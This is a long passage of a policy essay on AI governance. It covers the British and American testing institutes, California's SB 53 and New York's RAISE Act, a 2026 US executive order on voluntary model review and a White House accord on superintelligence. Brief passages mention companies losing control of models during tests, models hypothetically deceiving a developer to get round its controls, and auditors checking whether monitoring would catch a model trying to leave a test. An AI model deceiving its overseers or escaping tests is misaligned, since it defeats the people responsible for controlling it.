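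Smaller groups of members can cooperate more closely. The British and American bodies signed a memorandum in 2024 and have since tested models together. Joint testing could eventually save companies from repeating similar tests in ten countries, but only if each government accepted the others' results. No government has promised to do so.

### Compared with the robotics commission of 2014

Calo's Federal Robotics Commission would have had six tasks and no power to punish anyone. The two institutes now do much of that work:

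| Task in Calo's plan | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Fund basic research | Yes: more than £15 million in grants, mostly for work on AI risks | Partly: joint research with companies |
| Attract skilled engineers | Yes: staff from leading AI companies and universities | Partly: it hires experts, but has lost staff and two directors |
| Advise other agencies | Yes: for example, joint advice with the National Cyber Security Centre | Yes: it helps the agency that buys technology for the government to evaluate AI |
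| Advise lawmakers | Partly: it mainly advises ministers | Little: its remit concerns companies and other agencies |
| Bring together companies, officials, academics and campaigners | Mostly: it works with companies, researchers and other governments | Partly: it is the industry's main contact in government |
| File briefs in court cases | No known example | No known example |

The British institute largely performs at least four of the six tasks. The American centre clearly performs only one, although Calo was writing about the United States. Both also test products, which Calo's commission would not have done.

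Neither institute is the commission he wanted. He had in mind mainly robots and other machines that act on the physical world, while the institutes study general models. Someone who wanted help with a surgical robot or a delivery drone would still go to the regulator for that product. The institutes are at most a transformed version of his idea, and there is no evidence that the founders of either one took it from him. The British government cited secret knowledge and the lack of a common standard as its reasons for testing, and he gave different ones.

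Calo had also doubted that either NIST or the Office of Science and Technology Policy would be a suitable host. By October 2026 CAISSI was part of NIST, while some of its senior staff were due to report to the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The reported disputes over coordination suggest his concern was justified.

### First step or substitute

The strongest reason to see the institutes as a first step is their technical work. A law that requires safety tests is of little use if nobody knows how to run them. The British institute has built simulations, timed human experts on hacking tasks, and released its testing software. This is much like the exploratory work that the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a regulator to start with, and the FDA, like the institutes, began without a veto.

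A veto in April 2026 would also have been hard to use well. Officials would have known that Mythos Preview could take over one undefended practice network in three of ten attempts, but not how it would do against a bank with a security team, or how many attacks it might help defenders prevent. None of the tests had a pass mark, so a regulator would have had to decide mostly by which side bore the burden of proof.

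Three years after the Bletchley summit, neither the British institute nor the American centre has a legal right to see an unreleased model. Britain's science minister has said that testing might remain voluntary, according to MLex's *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*. The American centre is supposed to resist some foreign regulation. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation is a discouraging precedent, because ministers described it as an interim body that would soon get a firmer legal basis, and it never did.

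Voluntary testing can weaken the case for stronger measures, since a minister can point to the institute when asked what the government is doing about AI. Its effectiveness also depends heavily on companies' cooperation. Suppose ten companies are each about to release a model with a serious flaw, and testers find such flaws four times in five. If every company had to take part and fix whatever the testers found, an average of two flawed models would reach the public. If only seven took part, and half of those that learned of a flaw fixed it, the average would be 7.2. Raising the testers' success rate to 95% would lower that only to 6.7.

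These invented figures probably understate participation, because most of the leading American developers have signed agreements. Testers can also study a downloadable model without permission, as the American centre did with the Chinese models, although nobody can recall a model once it has been released this way. It is much harder to judge how often companies act on testers' findings, because they rarely have to disclose what they did.

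Governments could also require access without a veto. A company would have to let the institute test its most capable models before release and respond to the findings in writing, but would still decide whether to release them. Companies could no longer refuse to take part, and governments would not need to set a pass mark, which nobody yet knows how to do. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make such tests compulsory in the United States, though under the Department of Energy. The EU's AI Office already has a right of access, but its evaluation unit started at about a third the size of the British institute's current technical staff.

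## 2025–2026: voluntary vetting and outside audits in the United States

While British and American officials tested models by agreement with the companies, two American states imposed legal duties on developers. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December.

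### What California and New York require

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and places the most requirements on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious incidents, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

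The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's law, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
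|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Start | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Under SB 53 a developer must describe how far it uses outside evaluators, but it may use none. The law also defines incidents narrowly, counting a loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. The July break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California still has to settle much of this in practice, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI policy well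 beyond its borders.

### From Mythos Preview to a cancelled ceremony

Federal policy began to change after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them.

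Anthropic's decision affected national security because it determined which companies could defend themselves first, yet no law gave officials a say in it. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, then took a leading role in the administration's AI policy. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the checks officials were considering to the FDA's approval of new drugs. Taken literally, his comparison matched Tutt's 2017 proposal and implied a government veto.

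The order officials drafted contained no veto. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on 21 May, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, the president's former adviser on AI, had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement and help China catch up. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

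The objection to delay had some merit, because the draft reportedly asked developers to give the government access for up to 90 days before release. Neil Chilson, one of the critics of licensing in 2023, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have about six models under review at any time if each review took 90 days, but only two if it took 30. The testing centre, then called CAISI, seemed to have too few staff to review six at once.

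Some of the president's supporters disagreed with Sacks. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others in Trump's movement had asked for mandatory tests.

### The order of 2 June

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. The main change, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), was to cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. The process has five steps:

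1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government secrets, makes the final decision using a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with anyone else outside the company.
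3. Officials test the model.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who receive the model ahead of the public so that they can find and repair flaws in their systems.
5. The developer releases the model when it chooses. As Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted, officials cannot approve or block a launch.

The fourth step is close to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, except that officials help choose the recipients. Anthropic's release probably shaped the order, given the order's timing and emphasis on hacking.

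Section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This reassured the industry but conceded little, because a president cannot require licences without Congress. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that courts would quickly block any permit scheme that lacked a statute. The order does not specify consequences for companies that decline to take part, which leaves agencies free to reward those that do.

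Reactions in Congress did not follow party lines. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) quotes Mark Warner, a Democrat, supporting voluntary tests led by the NSA. Hawley, a Republican, wanted to make testing compulsory through his bill with Blumenthal, and Sanders said the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

### Pressure without a licence

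Events in June raised doubts about how voluntary the arrangement was. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and within days the federal government banned foreigners from using it. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute at New York University, called the move "chaotic". On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

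The legal basis for such restrictions is weak. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. But according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that this covers access to a chatbot, because its answers do not exist until someone asks for them. The Commerce Department could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled goods, but the relevant category belonged to a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in 2025.

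*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the scheme was voluntary "in name only". That is too strong a description of the June order, which a company could lawfully ignore. It is more persuasive as a description of the government's behaviour, because officials twice limited who could use a new model.

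Informal pressure can be worse for a company than a licence. A licensing law would normally set a standard to meet, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. OpenAI had none of these in June. When the signing fell through, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without an agreed process, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

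### A framework that outsiders could not read

The order gave officials 60 days to write the detailed rules, and they finished on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House described the rules to a larger group of companies but decided not to publish them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that they were still unpublished on 10 September. They remained unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not find out.

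People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. It excluded open-weight models, a large gap for a scheme concerned with hacking.

Officials have a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark, as Britain's institute does for hiding its methods. A published list of tasks would also reveal which attacks the NSA worries about most. The June order made the benchmarking classified. But the same reasoning does not justify hiding who may become a trusted partner, how the government protects a company's secrets, or what a company must do to take part. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that smaller developers could not tell whether the rules applied to them. A critic in *Trump signs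 executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. The people who build a covered model may therefore be unable to learn why it is covered.

### The White House Accord

The June order dealt with what attackers could do with a model. That summer's break-ins raised a different problem, because companies had lost control of models during their own tests. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

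The accord is about a page long and asks for four layers of protection, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

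Trump's task force on AI, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, began work in October. It told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December the companies agreed to dates for each layer, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

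| Layer | What the accord asks for | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking into other systems | Timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
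| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the other layers' reports and make sure problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies set no date for the auditors to finish. According to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, no one had fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor either. An auditor hired in December may therefore have no agreed standard to apply until at least the end of January.

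### Compared with Altman's reviews of 2015

Altman suggested in 2015 that developers might have to let outsiders review parts of their code once a project passed a certain checkpoint. OpenAI, four of its main competitors and the leading maker of AI chips have now accepted outside review. Both plans are meant to catch dangerous mistakes that a developer has missed or would rather not find.

When the auditors begin work, a modified version of Altman's suggestion will be in effect. The biggest difference is that Altman wanted regulation, whereas a company can leave the accord without breaking any law. Auditors under the accord also examine a company's controls, such as whether its monitoring would detect a model trying to leave a test, and need not read any code. This may be an improvement, because the code that trains a modern model reveals little about how the model will behave.

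There is no evidence that the accord came from Altman's post. The accord's layers look much more like those large American companies use to check their accounts: internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm, and a committee of independent directors that the auditors report to.

### Who chooses the auditor

AI auditing also lacks safeguards that accounting has. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had recently earned about $25 million a year for auditing it and another $27 million for other services. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, barring those auditors from selling many other services to clients they audit, and requiring independent directors to hire them. No such board inspects AI auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, noted that the accord does not define who is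 qualified to do the work, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to judge them. Desai's own firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the accord.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, suggests how much this could matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned each of them an auditor, paid the auditor from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that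 a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Auditors who had been reporting falsely could evidently measure correctly when their income did not depend on the result.

The safety of an AI model is harder to measure than smoke, so an AI auditor would have more room to be lenient without saying anything provably false. But the same remedy applies to both kinds of audit. The six companies could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors, without a new law.

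Even an honest auditor has limited influence. If one found that a company could not control its newest model, it would tell the board committee, which could delay the release or accept the risk. Under the accord, nobody outside the company could overrule that decision, and the public might never hear of it because companies do not have to publish audits.

### The case for voluntary rules

Supporters of the voluntary approach point to its speed. The companies are due to have auditors 93 days after signing the accord, while the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will start more than six years after the European Commission proposed them. Voluntary rules are also easier to correct. If auditors find that a test no longer measures anything useful, companies can replace it at their next meeting, but a legislature may need years to amend a law.

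The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also argued before the June order that CAISI was already testing models by agreement, without new legislation, and that an official with the power to block a release could one day use that power for political ends. The events of June gave this fear some support, although the officials involved acted without any law granting them such power.

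The argument from speed is stronger for the first steps than for the later ones. Hiring an auditor quickly is useful only if the auditor finishes the work and the company acts on it. Flexibility also makes promises easier to weaken, as happened in February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The accord itself acknowledges that Congress may eventually turn its measures into law.

State law may already make some of these promises harder to abandon. California requires large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators in their published plans, follow those plans, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company writes the accord's audit into its plan and then skips the audit, the attorney general could probably seek a penalty. The company could still change its plan, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

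### A self-regulatory body and regulatory markets

The task force may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Clayton knows this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. The commission supervises FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. FINRA has this power because the law requires most brokers to belong to it. Without a similar law, an AI body could expel a developer but not stop it from selling its models. None of the December deadlines concerned setting up a self-regulatory organisation.

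The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, had proposed a more demanding kind of private oversight in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They thought governments could decide what level of risk was acceptable but would struggle to write good technical rules. Under their plan, a government would set the required results and license several private regulators. Each developer would have to hire one and obey its rules.

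For example, a government might require that no more than one in 10,000 attempts to get a chatbot's help with a bomb succeed. One private regulator might inspect training data, and another might hire people to attack the finished model. Developers would choose the regulator whose method cost them least. If the chatbots under one regulator kept failing the government's own checks, that regulator would lose its licence and all its customers.

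Developers would still choose and pay their overseers, as they do under the accord, but the overseers would have reason to fear the government as well as their clients. This works if the government can measure results, but it works badly for rare catastrophes, because a lenient regulator may look as good as a strict one until a catastrophe happens. The agencies that rated mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis had official recognition and competed for the banks' business, and many of the investments they rated highest failed.

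Some members of Congress want to combine private testing with public power. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
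| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding standards; possible limits on how fast abilities grow; developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others |

Of the three bills, the first two come closest to Hadfield and Clark's plan. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Supporters of voluntary rules could fairly cite that delay in their favor. Congress had passed none of the bills by early December.

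### Federal override of state laws

Many AI companies would prefer one national rule to 50 state ones. Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws, but it has so far declined to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would create a national framework that limits state rules, but it had not become law by early December 2026.

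Trump tried another approach in December 2025. In an executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

The proposals in Congress have changed since then. Supporters of overriding state laws used to argue that states should stay out even if Congress passed no rules of its own. None of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws, although each would give federal officials more power than any state has taken. If one of them passed, a company could have to satisfy both a federal regulator and California. Until Congress or a court intervenes, the companies that signed the accord remain subject to SB 53, and the largest of them must also comply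 with the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027.

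## What determined which proposals survived

By December 2026, only one of the sixteen proposals below was clearly in force with the power its author had wanted. "Pending" means a legislature or a group of governments is still considering the proposal.

| Proposal | Function | Power proposed | Nearest form in December 2026 | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Robotics Commission (Calo, 2014) | Give officials technical expertise | Advice | British and American testing institutes | Transformed |
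| Demonstrations for regulators (Altman, 2015) | Track progress towards superhuman AI | Companies must show what their systems can do | Tests by agreement in Britain and the US; a legal right of access in the EU | Transformed |
| Ban on autonomous weapons (open letter, 2015) | Prevent an arms race | Treaty ban | Talks on a text until 2028 | Pending |
| Optional certificates (Scherer, 2016) | Reward safety testing | Strict liability for uncertified systems | None | Abandoned |
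| Machine intelligence commission (Mulgan, 2016) | Earn public trust | Inspection | None, since ministers broke up the advisory centre that replaced it | Transformed, then abandoned |
| "Red flag" law (Walsh, 2016) | Tell people they are dealing with a machine | Legal duty to disclose | EU rule for chatbots | Adopted in the EU |
| Approval before sale (Tutt, 2017) | Keep dangerous algorithms off the market | Veto | A bill in Congress | Pending |
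| Electronic personality (European Parliament, 2017) | Give victims someone to sue | Legal status for robots | None | Abandoned |
| Shared principles (Asilomar, 2017) | Agree on aims | None | OECD principles | Transformed |
| Algorithmic impact assessments (AI Now, 2018) | Find harm before public bodies use a system | Published study that outsiders can challenge | Canada's questionnaire | Transformed |
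| Halt to police facial recognition (American Civil Liberties Union, 2018) | Prevent wrongful identification and mass surveillance | National moratorium | City bans; EU limits on live use | Transformed |
| World scientific panel (France and Canada, 2018) | Assess the evidence | Advice | UN panel; International AI Safety Report | Transformed |
| Product liability for software (European Commission, 2022) | Compensate injured people | Strict liability | EU directive that applies from 9 December 2026 | Not yet in force |
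| AI Liability Directive (European Commission, 2022) | Help victims prove fault | Presumptions and access to evidence | None | Abandoned |
| Pause on the most capable AI (FLI, 2023) | Gain time for safety work | Halt to training | Bills in Congress | Pending |
| World inspectorate (OpenAI, 2023) | Check the most capable projects | Inspection and limits on release | A call by 21 governments | Pending |

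All four pending proposals would let an authority forbid something. Three of the six transformed proposals never involved power over anyone, and the other three lost at least some of the power they originally included. Stronger proposals therefore did worse, but this pattern has several possible causes. A proposal might survive because a shock made the problem visible, because an existing law or institution could absorb it, because companies accepted it, because officials could measure compliance, or because it did not weaken a country against its rivals.

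### Shocks and policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain in a 1984 book why lawmakers take up an idea at one time and ignore it at another. He thought the problems people worry about, the solutions specialists have prepared, and the political mood develop largely separately. When all three align, a "policy window" opens, and people who have been promoting a solution have a short time to get it enacted. The theory predicts that lawmakers will pass a law soon after a dramatic event, but only if someone has a suitable solution ready.

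Timing and weak opposition helped the EU's ban on "nudification" apps. The Grok scandal came while lawmakers were already amending the AI Act, and few politicians had any reason to defend the apps.

ChatGPT's effect on the AI Act is harder to judge. Schiff (2026) writes in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* that people in the EU who had worked on AI for years were "largely blindsided" by the popularity of generative AI in late 2022. Uuk (2026) disagrees in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. The Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, and other groups had warned in August 2021 that the draft did not deal with general-purpose models. Slovenia, which then chaired the meetings of national governments, suggested that November that such models might need separate treatment, and France pursued the idea in 2022. Stuart Russell also sent the Commission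 20 pages of comments on a draft. He told the Deccan Herald, in *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*, that anything missing from the draft's list of high-risk uses "would not count".

Uuk helped shape these rules and has reason to present them as a success, but the dates support this account. National governments agreed their position six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for ChatGPT to have inspired it. ChatGPT probably influenced the rules in 2023, when Parliament added stricter duties for the models themselves. Even then, members of Parliament kept largely the same main narratives about AI, on subjects such as surveillance and global competition, according to *How the European Parliament discussed AI*, a summary from CAIS, a German centre for internet research. This is compatible with Kingdon's theory, because a shock can make an existing solution urgent without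 changing anyone's view of the problem.

ChatGPT was at least as great a shock in the United States as in the EU, but Congress passed no licensing law. Kingdon's theory can explain the difference, because the EU had a bill halfway through its legislature while Congress had only held hearings. But the theory is hard to prove wrong, because anyone using it can explain almost any failure by saying that the politics were not ready.

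Timing alone is also weak evidence that an incident led to a law. Suppose notable AI incidents happen at random, twice a year on average. About 63% of new laws would then pass within six months after an incident, even if lawmakers ignored every incident. A law that deals with the particular thing that went wrong, as the nudification ban did, is better evidence. The revised Product Liability Directive passed without any comparable AI accident.

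### A law or institution that can take the idea in

If existing institutions matter most, proposals should survive where a current law or agency can absorb them, and should lose the parts that do not fit.

The AI Act is the best example of a proposal that built on existing regulation. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) described its conformity assessments as an adaptation of EU product safety law. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls the finished law a hybrid that still focuses largely on product safety and standards. Commission officials could reuse a procedure that companies, testing firms and national inspectors already knew, while Tutt had to design a new agency.

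The older system did not determine every outcome. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), the European Parliament insisted on adding protection for fundamental rights, despite pressure from the Commission. One result was the fundamental rights impact assessment, which has no equivalent in the rules for products such as kettles and lifts.

The agency that takes on a proposal can also determine how much power the proposal keeps. The American testing centre is part of NIST, which does not regulate companies. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) classes NIST's main guide to managing AI risks as voluntary, with no approval requirement of its own. A proposal that goes to NIST is therefore likely to become advice, even if it was meant to be binding.

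Some proposals failed even though they had an institution behind them. An institution helps a proposal survive only if it is hard to close and can make decisions over objections. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had a department, staff and a budget, but it was never established in law, so ministers could break it up without asking Parliament. Campaigners against autonomous weapons worked through a convention that had already banned blinding lasers, but its consensus rule allowed a few states to block them.

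### What companies wanted

A third possibility is that proposals survived when they required little of companies, and that companies got the others weakened or stopped. Much of what happened in the United States fits this. California replaced the yearly audits proposed in SB 1047 with disclosure, New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and federal testing is voluntary.

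Companies tried to influence the rules. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, calculated that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of them. These figures measure effort or access, so they don't show whether companies got the rules they wanted.

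The AI Act's reliance on self-assessment shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) reports that large technology companies lobbied for self-assessment while the Commission was first drafting the law, and the draft included it. But manufacturers of products such as kettles have long assessed their own products under the same EU system, so the Commission might well have chosen self-assessment even if no technology company had asked for it.

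#### How the rules for general-purpose models changed

The 2023 negotiations are a better test, because the lobbying changed partway through. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, reconstructs them from official documents, companies' position papers and records of lobbying meetings. Until June, large American companies lobbied heavily against strict duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers did not give way. Two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, then lobbied much more actively. France, Germany and Italy turned against strict duties, and the deal in December was weaker than Parliament's text.

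The American companies had lobbied throughout, so their pressure alone cannot explain the change. Wang thinks the start-ups succeeded because they had special access to their own governments, seemed more credible on technical questions, and shared Europe's wish to depend less on foreign technology. Corporate Europe Observatory also considers their role decisive. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) points out that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was one of Mistral's advisers and shareholders.

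Wang exaggerates how far lawmakers retreated. The thesis describes the result for most general-purpose models as little more than encouragement for developers to regulate themselves, but those developers still have binding duties on copyright and training data. It is also unclear whether lobbying changed officials' positions. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an opinion article, reports that French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives in October 2023, after which the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly" rules. Habeck might have said the same without the meeting, because both France and Germany wanted strong domestic AI companies.

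This is a general weakness of research on lobbying. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) observes that researchers usually study issues on which groups lobbied and know little about how often those groups get what they want without lobbying. If a government already shares a company's aims, the company's lobbying will look influential even if it made no difference.

#### Influence over what people discuss

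Companies can also affect which problems lawmakers consider. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, none with employees of general-purpose model developers. In 15 of the interviews, experts named this agenda-setting as a source of industry influence; fewer named direct advocacy. Most did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would shut out small competitors, the main fear of licensing's critics.

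Birhane and colleagues counted 249 signs of capture in 100 news articles. The most frequent justifications included claims that regulation stifles innovation and that the national interest requires a lighter approach. The researchers say they did not measure how far capture had gone or what caused it, and their count depends on what journalists chose to report.

Subtler influence is even harder to identify. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses, for assumptions about AI that speakers shared. But a transcript alone rarely shows whether a senator who repeats an industry assumption learned it from a lobbyist or believes it because the evidence supports it.

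If companies shape which problems get attention, they also influence Kingdon's windows. Wang describes research by Shaleen Khanal and colleagues that applies Kingdon's theory to large technology companies. The researchers argue that these companies can affect all three elements of the theory, for example by controlling what people see on social media, supplying the technical tools governments use, and lobbying. A window that seems to open by itself may therefore open partly because of the companies, which may also help to close it.

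What companies wanted seems to explain what lawmakers removed from a bill better than whether the bill passed. Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but Congress did not provide it. The EU adopted strict liability for defective software and a ban on nudification apps, although both can be expensive for companies. Most of the companies that answered the Commission's consultation in 2020 accepted some binding rules, though they wanted laxer ones than campaign groups did.

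### Whether anyone can check compliance

A rule that officials can check easily should have a better chance than one that requires them to decide whether a model is safe. The duty to disclose bots survived, and officials can test compliance with a short conversation. The EU and California both chose thresholds based on training computation, which developers can estimate in advance. A world inspectorate would have no agreed quantity to measure to identify a violation.

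Lawmakers often pass rules before anyone knows how to check compliance. The EU enacted its duties for high-risk systems without the necessary technical standards, then postponed the duties largely because the standards were late. Under New York City's hiring law, by contrast, the impact ratio was easy to calculate, but outsiders could not tell which employers had to publish one.

Measurement therefore seems to explain delays and poor enforcement after a law has passed better than it explains which proposals lawmakers adopted. Ethics principles spread widely even though hardly anyone can prove that a company has broken one, which may have made them easier for companies to accept.

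### Rivalry between states

States can be expected to resist a rule that weakens them against a competitor and accept one that applies only at home or weakens their competitors just as much. The weapons ban, the pause and the inspectorate would all affect military or economic competition, and all are still pending. Rivalry also affects how governments treat each other's laws. Kroet (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose its code of practice, a voluntary guide that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. In the same article, two campaign groups complained that technology companies had "structural advantages" while experts were drafting the code. A foreign government and its companies may therefore apply pressure at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

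China does not fit this explanation easily. It has required companies to file chatbots with its internet regulator since 2023, even while trying to catch up with the United States. Its government evidently thought political control was worth some delay, and it limited that delay by exempting research and services for foreigners.

Rivalry can even make rules stricter. In early 2023, strict EU duties for general-purpose models would have fallen mostly on American companies. France and Germany withdrew their support once they had promising developers of their own. Both Wang's account and an explanation based on rivalry predict this, since the start-ups were both lobbyists and national champions.

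The Cold War nuclear and missile treaties show that bitter rivals can accept inspections if each expects to gain more from restraining the other than it loses. Rivalry is an obstacle mainly when a government thinks the burden would fall mostly on its own side, or does not trust the other side to comply.

### Three close pairs

Comparing proposals that are alike in most respects removes some of the confusion. The table below covers three such pairs and shows whether each explanation would have predicted the difference in outcome.

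| Explanation | Advisory testing got further than approval | Product liability passed; the AI Liability Directive did not | Limits on facial recognition got further than the weapons ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | No: ChatGPT raised interest in both | No: neither followed a famous AI accident | No: both problems had years of publicity |
| Existing host | Partly: NIST could test models but not license them | Yes: product liability already had an EU law | Yes: a city council decides by majority |
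| Companies | Yes: a test does not block a sale | No: the stricter rule passed | Unclear: some companies supported limits in both cases |
| Measurement | Yes: approval needs a pass mark | Partly: defects are often easier to show than carelessness | Yes: a city can check what its police buy |
| Rivalry | Yes: a refusal could delay a national champion | Weakly: American criticism came just before the withdrawal | Yes: a city gives up no military advantage |

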